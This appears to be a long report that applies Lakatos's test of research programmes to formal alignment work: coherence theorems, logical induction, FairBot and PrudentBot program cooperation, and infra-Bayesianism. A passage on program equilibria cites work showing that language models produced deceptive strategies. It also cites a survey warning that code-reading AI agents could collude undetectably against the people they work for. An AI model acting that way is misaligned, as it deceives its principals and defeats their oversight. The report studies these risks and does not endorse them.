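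The explanation of a cycle in yeast has done worse. Yeast makes the sugar trehalose and breaks it down again, and mutants that can't make it usually fail to process a sudden supply of glucose. In the simulations behind *Fatal attraction in glycolysis*, only about one mutant cell in a thousand succeeded. The proposed explanation was that the cycle slows down the steps that consume ATP and releases phosphate for later steps. If so, we might expect extra phosphate to rescue the mutants. *A tps1Δ persister-like state in Saccharomyces cerevisiae is regulated by MKT1* reports that it does not, and that the mutants don't switch on the genes that respond to phosphate starvation either. The pathway clearly matters to yeast, but these results count against phosphate recycling as the reason.

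The most awkward case for Wentworth comes from Jakowec and Finkel's own laboratory. Starving *E. coli* also cycle trehalose, which uses ATP, and Jakowec and Finkel think this helps the cell monitor its carbon supply. But when they disabled the cycle, the mutants had more ATP and outcompeted normal cells in mixed cultures. If the cycle's benefit outweighed the loss of ATP, we would expect the mutants to lose. The benefit may still be greater outside the laboratory, where food is less predictable. But unless someone names conditions in which normal cells should win and then tests them, this reply protects the theory in the same way as the dust cloud that is supposed to hide the missing planet in Lakatos's story.

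There is also no limit to the functions one could propose. Liebermeister points out that whether a cycle counts as futile depends on what we assume is good for the cell. Bacteria in a compost heap may benefit from warmth, and if we count heat as a benefit, some cycles are no longer futile. Jakowec and Finkel mention that heat might also act as a fever against viruses that infect bacteria. Any of these ideas could be true, but someone who can add benefits after seeing the cycle can find a function for every cycle. So Shimi was right to worry about the general version of the fallback. Wentworth can answer him only if researchers name specific functions before the experiment and count the failures as well as the successes.

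### Fixing what the utility is about

The same freedom makes the delivery robot that drives in circles a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Wentworth and David Lorell addressed this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which considers a system that moves between states, where each action fully determines the next state and only the final state has any value. Suppose the system can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. It then chooses A over B when it starts in A, and B over A when it starts in B. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally good. The same is true of every other pair, so the system can only be maximising a utility that is equal everywhere. The theory therefore rules out this behaviour for any system whose utility differs between final states. If we also allow rewards along the way, it again rules out nothing.

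A commenter replied that this moves the difficulty to choosing what the utility is about, and asked why an advanced AI should have preferences over the things we picked. Wentworth answered that a system that carries out long-term plans has to steer parts of the world far away from itself, and that the theorem is non-trivial for exactly those parts. The commenter still thought the step from having long-term preferences to being a relentless optimiser was too large. The theorem can't settle that question, and because it leaves out uncertainty, it also doesn't show that such a system would have consistent probabilities.

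Economists did fix what the utility was about, and they found a clear failure. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices:

- a certain million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of one million, or a 10% chance of five million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of one and five million, and let getting nothing have utility zero. The first choice requires 0.11 × u₁ to be greater than 0.10 × u₅, and the second requires the opposite, so no utility function for money allows both. One can reply that getting nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a certain million. That may well be true, but this reply adds a benefit after the fact, as the heat does for bacteria, and it needs the same kind of independent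 support.

### Five kinds of success

Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly discussed predictions, but a theory of agents is partly mathematical and can succeed in other ways too. The five kinds of success below combine Lakatos's criterion with mathematical criteria from Hallett and Corfield. This is not a standard list, and researchers can fake each kind of success.

A theory of agents can succeed by solving a problem posed outside its own research programme. During the Second World War, a US Navy officer complained that tests of ordnance went on for thousands of rounds after the result had become obvious. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald found a rule for deciding after every round whether to stop, which typically halves the number of rounds. To check such a success, we ask who posed the problem and whether the solution needed the theory's hard core. Expected utility theory gets only partial credit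 for Wald's rule, because he found it without the theory. He and Jacob Wolfowitz later treated the test as a decision with costs to prove that no other rule does better on average. The usual way to fake this kind of success is to translate the problem into the programme's own terms and solve the translation. For example, a question about how to make a real machine accept correction is answered with a theorem about an idealised agent whose designers can write down its utility function.

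A single construction that removes several separate anomalies is also impressive. Lhuilier's formula did this for solids with tunnels, hollows and ring-shaped faces. Researchers can fake this kind of success by joining unrelated repairs with "and", or by giving one difficulty three names and claiming three solutions. So we should check that researchers already treated the anomalies as separate, and that the construction doesn't contain a separate part for each. MIRI's 2014 agenda helps with the first check, because it listed decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility as different topics before anyone had a solution.

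Impossibility proofs can be valuable when they redirect work. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the efficiency of an ideal heat engine depends only on its two operating temperatures. In modern terms, an engine that works between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. Rudolf Diesel later designed his engine to come as close as he could to Carnot's ideal. An impossibility proof about agents should count as a success if it changes what people work on and its assumptions hold for what they were trying to build, since it is easy to prove that something nobody wanted is impossible.

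It is also easy to cite a theorem for more than it proves. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that this happens in a familiar argument about AI, where people often cite a group of theorems to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one that some alternative beats in some cases and equals in the rest. According to the post, none of the theorems states this. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but not that an agent loses anything by violating them.

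A confirmed prediction about a trained system would come closest to what Ngo asked for, but not everyone in the field is looking for one. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he could hardly see how experiments would be relevant to his work, since powerful agents don't exist yet. A commenter replied that humans and current AI models do exist, and that if we can't learn anything about either from a theory of agency, we have little reason to trust it about superintelligence. Another commenter, aysja, defended Altair by listing ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Turing machines and Landauer's limit.

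Landauer's limit is a useful example for both defenders and critics of formal agendas. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Experiments did not get close to this limit until 2012. A theorist can therefore be right half a century before the experiment, and it would be unfair to demand immediate results. But Landauer gave a number, so it was clear what measurement would contradict him. A theorist of agency could similarly write down what a network will do before anyone trains it, and what we should expect instead if the network only imitates its training data. Measurements of how coherent language models' preferences are could test such predictions. A theorist could fake a success by choosing the utility function, or the part of the network to examine, after seeing the results.

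Finally, engineers may adopt a method from the theory. Biologists who model metabolism routinely assume that a cell maximises something, often its growth, and calculate what follows. In *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism*, a team investigated why one bacterium seemed to need so much energy to grow. They developed an optimisation method to search for futile cycles and listed the 130 smallest, which had between 2 and 11 reactions each. They needed no opinion about agency to do this, so their use of the method is better evidence than a believer's would be. But we also have to ask whether the method came from the theory. Engineers train many AI systems to maximise a reward, and a decision theorist could accurately describe this as applied expected utility theory, but that would give the theorist credit for methods that engineers developed largely by trial and error.

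### Questions for each agenda

To judge whether an agenda has had a success of any of these kinds, we can ask five questions:

1. What is the hard core?
2. What was the anomaly?
3. What did researchers change in response?
4. What came out that nobody had put in?
5. Did a rival get there too?

Expected utility theory does fairly well on these questions in its first major episode. Its core at that stage was the idea that a gamble is worth the average of what it might bring. The anomaly was a problem that Nicolas Bernoulli raised in 1713. In its usual form, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 ducat if this happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third and so on. The average winnings are

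½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which is infinite, though nobody would pay much to play. In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli made a change. He averaged the logarithm of the player's wealth instead of the wealth itself, because an extra ducat matters less to a rich person. For a player with no other money, the game is then worth exactly 2 ducats.

This result doesn't count as a new success, because Bernoulli made the change in order to get a sensible answer. But he also applied the rule to a merchant who is shipping goods worth 10,000 roubles, with a 5% chance of losing them, and can insure them for 800. The insurance costs more than the average loss of 500. Under the rule, the merchant should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 roubles, a threshold that nobody had built into the rule.

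The fifth question matters because Gabriel Cramer had solved the coin game ten years before Bernoulli, using the square root in place of the logarithm. Both rules remove the anomaly, so we can't use the game to decide which is better. But they differ on when the merchant should insure. Under Cramer's rule, he should insure only if the rest of his fortune is below about 540 roubles, roughly a tenth of Bernoulli's figure. Observing which merchants buy insurance could therefore give us some reason to prefer one rule as an account of their behaviour.

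This question will often be harder to answer for formal alignment agendas, because few people work on them. If no rival has reached a result, it may depend on the programme's core, or perhaps nobody else has tried. The best evidence would come from problems that several groups attempted with different methods, and those are mostly outside problems.

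## Applying the test to logical induction and provability-based cooperation

MIRI's early mathematics is a good first case for the five questions because the institute published its problems before it had solutions. Two of its main topics also involve a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem was an obstacle to designing a machine that trusts its improved successor, but researchers also used it to show how two programs can cooperate after reading each other's code.

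### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the delivery robot can rewrite its own software, but only after proving that the new version will be safe. The new version will likewise take a route only if it has proved the route safe. The robot can't check every future journey, so it needs a general argument that whatever the new version proves is true, and therefore that any route it takes will be safe.

Löb's theorem blocks this argument if both versions use the same formal system. By the theorem, if a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □A → A ("if this system can prove A, then A is true"), it can also prove A. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would prove □A → A even when A is 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system can do this. The robot could hand over to a version with a weaker system, whose proofs it can show to be reliable, but that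 version would need an even weaker successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle affects only machines that act on proofs, so MIRI partly created this problem for itself. The wish behind it goes back to David Hilbert, who wanted mathematicians to prove that their own methods were reliable. Gödel showed in 1931 that they can't fully do so. Mathematicians still trust their future reasoning most of the time, and are usually right to. A machine with degrees of belief about mathematics might be able to trust its own future reasoning too.

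### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give a probability of 10% that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is, just as they imply that 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be equally sure of both. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

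"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of beliefs about unproved mathematical claims. Most came from philosophers, logicians and statisticians with no connection to MIRI, so the problem arose outside MIRI's own programme. In 1967, for example, Leonard Savage wanted reasoners to fall back on frequencies, as when they give a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7, and Ian Hacking looked for a weaker kind of consistency that a reasoner with limited time could achieve.

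Some of the properties are easy to achieve in a useless way. A reasoner could give every statement probability 0, list all possible proofs, and change the 0 to 1 whenever a proof turned up. It would end up right about every theorem, but only after finding the proof. In 2012 Abram Demski described a computable method whose probabilities become fully consistent in the limit, but that alone doesn't make the earlier probabilities sensible. Hutter and colleagues proposed a more attractive set of probabilities in 2013, and Demski and Will Sawin then proved that no computer can even approximate it.

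### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The market consists of:

- a slow prover, which publishes more theorems each day (on day n, for example, everything with a proof of at most n characters)
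- the reasoner, which posts prices each day and has to accept all trades at those prices
- traders, which are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell, and whose computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the prover publishes the theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has at most $5 at stake until then. After that, every new share costs 50 cents and is certainly worth $1, so its gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

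A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover will never prove or disprove φ or ψ individually, but will eventually publish "φ or ψ" as a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. At least one of the two lots must then be worth $10, although nobody will ever find out which. This counts as a gain because the definition values a trader's shares in every way the published theorems still allow.

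Such prices are hard to find because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, but false and worthless if its price is 50 cents or more. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price will settle the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist for many statements at once. Their algorithm merges the traders into one, adding more of them over time and limiting what each can lose. It then sets prices that keep the merged trader's gains within a fixed limit.

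### Goals and by-products

Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed the algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more turned out to follow. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining five, and it is unclear whether it has the other two.

The proofs mostly follow one pattern, which is to assume that the prices lack a property and describe a trader that would profit. If the price of a statement kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price eventually settles. Similar arguments show that the final prices are fully consistent, and also give results about what happens before the prover catches up:

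- If a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is.
- If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- If exactly one of several statements must be true, and the prover can establish this, their prices come to add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which one it is.
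- If a statement amounts to "my price on day n will be below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents.

The result about lists of theorems is the most striking. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he had reason to believe the next one before anyone proved it.

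These by-products less obviously count as new. Garrabrant and colleagues certainly wanted them, but on Worrall's version of the rule that matters less than whether the construction had to use the results. The criterion contains nothing about digits or lists of theorems. The proofs use different traders for different properties, but the criterion already covers all those traders, so it didn't need a separate repair for each property. The result about self-referring statements deserves less credit, because the continuity requirement was included specifically to handle them.

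*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) highlights another by-product, which bears on the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor (any reasoner that meets the criterion) comes to trust its own later beliefs. In the long run, it will give φ a probability of at least about 95% on the assumption that it will later rate φ above 95%, with an allowance for paradoxical statements about those later beliefs.

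The robot has to rely on what its successor will do on a particular day, but the theorem covers only what the same reasoner will believe in the long run. MIRI had replaced a question about proofs and actions with one about probabilities. By Lakatos's standard the change looks progressive, since people outside the institute had wanted an answer to the new question for decades. But the new question hasn't so far led to a solution of the original problem, as Lagrange's new question about equations did.

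### Carnap's zero again

In the limit, a logical inductor never gives probability zero to a statement that the prover can't refute. The proof uses a trader that starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since the prover can't refute the statement, each share might be worth $1, and the trader would have exploited the market. This applies to universal laws too, so logical induction avoids Carnap's zero.

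Hintikka's systems and Solomonoff's prior had done so decades earlier, but logical induction improves on Solomonoff's prior in mathematics. If we apply his prior to a list of arithmetical statements, the probability that the first n axioms of arithmetic are all true falls to zero as n grows. A logical inductor keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, and does the same for the infinitely many axioms of standard set theory, provided they are consistent.

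Hintikka's systems still have the advantage of approaching certainty about a law as favourable cases accumulate. Haim Gaifman proposed a similar requirement for mathematical statements in 1964, and a logical inductor fails it. The inductor will come to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail, but the probability it gives to "no search will ever succeed" does not approach 100%.

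This failure is a consequence of computability. Sawin and Demski proved that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's requirement while also being consistent in a weak sense and avoiding extreme probabilities without proof. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) similarly shows that, in inductive logic, no computable probability function satisfies Gaifman and Marc Snir's axioms if the language is rich enough to express the hypotheses that interest scientists, and that Gaifman's condition is the reason. These impossibility proofs are useful in the way Carnot's was, because they show anyone who wants to complete Carnap's project which requirement to give up.

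### Results without dates

The theorems describe the long run without specifying when it begins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to zero on day 23. No record of the prices a real reasoner has posted so far could therefore show that it isn't a logical inductor, much as almost any total demand is compatible with rational consumers.

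No general method can supply the missing dates, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, deadlines by which its price must be within 10 cents of $1, within 1 cent, and so on. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. Eventually we would either find a proof or see the price miss a deadline, because an unprovable statement's price settles below $1. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability.

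The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues admit this, and say it should be compared with Solomonoff's reasoner rather than with practical software. They hope the algorithm's way of combining many traders will eventually lead to useful methods.

The remaining gaps matter more for a theory of agents. A logical inductor can't concentrate on the statements that a decision depends on, so a robot choosing between the tunnel and the ring road can't direct it to statements about the tunnel. Logical induction also lacks a clear account of what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem is proved, standard logic lets us derive anything from its falsity, including 1 = 2. The robot has the same problem when it compares its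 options. If it can prove from its own code that it will take the tunnel, then "the robot takes the ring road" is false, and logic alone gives no sensible answer about what would happen if it did.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave these problems open. They also leave open how old facts can support a new theory, the question behind Zahar's amendment.

### Programs that read each other's code

MIRI did have a result about choices, from a workshop in April 2013. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gets a player 1 more point whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

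Game theorists had already asked whether computer programs could do better if each could read the other's code. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. It gets a payoff of 2 against itself, and no opponent can exploit it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the general idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of the McAfee and Howard program ends the cooperation, as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The programs also can't run each other to see what happens, because each run would start another, without end.

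Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is harder to see what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on the other's. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Then:

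1. By the design of the programs, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, so are A and B separately, and by step 1 both are true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable.
4. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument does not require the programs to be alike. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, even use different formal systems.

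FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a fault. They point out that a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse is in a sense cooperating with its host, but nobody feels obliged to help it spread in return. Their second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with the unconditional cooperator.

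"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma: Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic" could not show that PrudentBot is the best possible program, and it describes several obstacles to any useful definition of "best". One is that for any program, there is an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with every other program. The paper also considers whether its results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers "no, not yet".

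### Limited proofs, simulations and language models

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can finish. Barasz and colleagues noted that a version with a large enough limit on proof length would behave the same way. Critch proved a resource-bounded version of Löb's theorem and used it to show that bounded programs can cooperate. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published this work in 2019.

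That year Caspar Oesterheld published a rival program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two copies play each other, they start a chain of simulations that ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and the others copy it. A drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based FairBots can cooperate with each other.

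Researchers have recently brought language models into these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs and tested how well they could predict what other programs would do. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the proof about FairBot, then proposes a more practical method in which language models approximately interpret each other's programs. A language model can misread a program, so FairBot's guarantee against exploitation doesn't carry over to this method.

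*Math for AI safety* (2026) connects provability-based cooperation to logical induction. FairBot only distinguishes what it has proved within its limit from what it hasn't, and a logical inductor's probabilities would allow finer judgements. The survey also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people couldn't detect. Cooperation like PrudentBot's therefore benefits the programs but not necessarily anyone else.

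Existing theory doesn't determine which outcome to expect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium in fixed actions of the ordinary game is also a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their opponents. Mutual defection therefore remains possible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* explains that any achievable division of the payoffs is also possible if it gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

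### The five questions

Neither group applied Lakatos's test to its own work, so the answers and verdicts below are this report's own.

| Question | Logical induction | Cooperation by proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Good reasoning is reasoning that no efficient strategy can exploit | Agents choose by what they can prove about each other |
| Anomaly | Probability theory allows no uncertainty about logical consequences | Programs cooperate only with exact copies |
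| Change | Only efficient traders count | Proofs about behaviour replace comparison of code |
| What came out | Ten further properties, most of which others had asked for | Cooperation across programming languages and formal systems |
| Rivals | Hintikka and Solomonoff on universal laws, Demski on consistency in the limit | Oesterheld's simulations |

As mathematics, logical induction is arguably progressive. The problem came from outside the programme, and the solution fits the advice in MIRI's 2014 agenda to look for an ideal solution before a practical one. No rival in the table had assigned sensible probabilities to so many kinds of statement before proof. A critic can fairly object that not much has followed. Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to replace perfect reasoners in models from game theory and economics, but ten years later such uses seem rare. Still, the programme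 hasn't retreated into problems of its own making. Savage had already asked in 1967 for a theory that takes the effort of thinking into account, and the lack of one is still among the main gaps.

Logical induction has had no success as a model of real reasoners. It also can't clearly fail as one until someone specifies when its predictions should hold, at least for particular kinds of statement.

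Provability-based cooperation is a smaller success. It solved a problem that game theorists had posed, and surprisingly, two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that creates the Löbian obstacle. But Oesterheld's program achieves robust cooperation without the hard core, and the theory rules out too little to predict what real agents will do. Ngo counts the result among the field's deep insights but concedes that nobody has yet built on it in ways that make its depth obvious.

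Barasz and colleagues credit the theorem about two FairBots to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. The early contributor who sees little connection between agent foundations and the AIs now being developed also mentioned that the cooperation paper credits them with its main result. They have "a bit of allergy to overselling" and leave it to others to decide whether the field deserves money or prestige. The experiments with language models, which are in the contributor's own area, are a partial exception to the contributor's view. But the experiments seem to owe more to Tennenholtz's set-up than to Löb's theorem, so they do little to refute that view.

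## Applying the test to infra-Bayesianism and natural latents

Logical induction handles facts that a reasoner could work out with more time. The delivery robot also has to act in a world that it could never describe completely. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents in this position. In their work on natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds that know the same world must share a concept. Both agendas were still producing results in 2026. Wentworth and Lorell publish their failures, which makes it unusually easy to see what they changed afterward.

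### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards the ones that predict best. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses on the list is true. Suppose an agent can buy a bet every day that pays 1 if it wins. The agent thinks the chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.6, but it is really 0.5. The results fit 0.6 better than 0.3, so after a thousand days the agent will be practically certain of 0.6. If the bet costs 0.55, the agent will buy it every day and lose 0.05 each time on average. More evidence won't help, because 0.5 isn't on the agent's list.

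In this case we could add 0.5 to the list. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't work in general. The real world contains the agent and other systems of comparable complexity, so no list the agent could compute with will include an exact description of it. Some of those systems also respond to what they expect the agent to do. Human drivers, for example, learn to anticipate how autonomous cars behave.

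In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had raised the problem of agents inside their worlds. Kosoy's approach to it is part of a broader programme begun in 2018, the learning-theoretic agenda. Its aim is to describe good agents by what they can provably learn, and eventually to define in those terms what it means for an AI to pursue its user's goals. Learning theorists usually measure success by regret, the difference between what an agent got and what the best policy would have got. For the agent with the two false hypotheses, regret grows by 0.05 a day forever.

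### Sets of probabilities

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent rates each action by its lowest average result under any distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest rating. Suppose a bet pays 1 if won and nothing otherwise, and the agent knows only that the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. It rates the bet at 0.3, so it prefers a sure 0.35. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would value the bet at 0.45 and take it.

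That choice alone could just be pessimism, since a Bayesian who was sure the chance was 0.3 would also take the 0.35. To rule this out, we can also offer the agent the opposite bet, which pays 1 if the first bet loses. That bet has a chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent prefers a sure 0.45. No single probability explains both choices, because the first bet's chance of winning would have to be at most 0.35 and its chance of losing at most 0.45, but the two must add up to 1.

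Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people choose in this way when they bet on urns with unknown contents. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley later developed theories of belief based on sets of probabilities, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Engineers also plan for the worst case in robust reinforcement learning. So most of Kosoy and Appel's change came from earlier work. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this and point out one difference, which is that each member of an infra-Bayesian set includes a number as well as a distribution.

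The extra number solves a known problem with learning. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win 1. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you win 1 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. If you plan to guess black, you win on every black or yellow ball, so your chance of winning is exactly 2/3. If you plan to guess red, your chance could be as low as 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. A worst-case reasoner therefore plans to guess black.

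Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply updates every distribution in the set, the chance of black could be as low as 0, since all 60 balls might be yellow, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. The agent switches to red and abandons a plan it had good reason to make.

The infra-Bayesian update adds to each distribution the winnings it would have produced in the case that didn't happen. If there are k black balls, a yellow ball would have won with probability (60 − k)/90, so the two guesses are now worth:

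- black: k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3, whatever k is
- red: 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 1/3 if k = 60

The agent sticks with black. In 2007 the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff had already published rules for updating sets of probabilities, and those rules also keep an agent to its plans.

### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box usually get $1,000,000. But taking both gets you $1,000 more, whatever is in the closed box.

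Worst-case reasoning seems to give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes only the closed box, the worst case is that it's empty. Taking both boxes guarantees at least $1,000, so the agent takes both. Kosoy and Appel avoided this with what they call Nirvana, an imaginary, infinitely good outcome that the agent receives whenever its choice contradicts the prediction. Because the agent looks only at the worst case, it ignores any world in which it would reach Nirvana.

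| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, without the device | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both, without the device | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box, with the device | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both, with the device | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The device can sensibly be read to mean that the agent should disregard worlds in which a reliable predictor is wrong. But Worrall's principle rules out using the same fact both to construct a theory and to support it, so if one adds a rule to get a particular answer, that answer can't support the theory.

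It also fails on a variant of the problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full. An agent that would do so should get the million. But the agent has to consider a world in which the predictor predicted that it would take both boxes and so left the large one empty. In that world the agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana, and the worst case is again an empty box. The device works if the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake, because the agent can then see a full box and contradict the prediction.

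Aryal and colleagues programmed an infra-Bayesian agent and report that it makes the best choice in Newcomb's problem. In their version, one box holds $1 and the other may hold $10. An agent that always takes only the second box is more likely to get the $10 than one that always takes both, by 2α − 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy, but it gives up the $1. Taking one box is therefore better when 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, or when accuracy is above 55%, and the agent switches from two boxes to one at that point.

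This result weakly supports infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn and no set of probabilities to be cautious about. Any program that compared whole policies using the same information would make the same choice. Aryal and colleagues say that evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever would be the best news, also takes one box but for the wrong reason. They may be right, but the experiment can't show it because the two theories recommend the same action.

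### What the regret bounds guarantee

Kosoy and Appel's better results are about learning. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Each machine has a set of possible distributions, and in every round an adversary may pick any member of the set. The agent doesn't know the sets and has to learn about them from the results. Kosoy gives an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret, and lower bounds that show how regret must grow with the problem's difficulty.

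Appel and Kosoy extended this to a much wider range of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. They improved on the best earlier bounds in two special cases, one of them a standard form of robust reinforcement learning, though they did not consider how much computing time an agent would need. These improvements are a success on an outside problem, since people with no connection to alignment had been trying to improve the same bounds.

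This standard is weaker than it sounds, however, because regret is measured against the best result the agent could have guaranteed. The agent that turned down the bet for a sure 0.35 has no regret by this measure, even if the chance of winning was 0.5. Such caution is reasonable when an adversary may be choosing the odds, but it gives up a lot of expected reward when the environment is merely complicated.

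Aryal and colleagues measured this loss using two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "safe" world these are the only payouts, but in a "risky" world the player also occasionally loses 1,000 on the 0.7 machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always chose the machine that looked best at the time.

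| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
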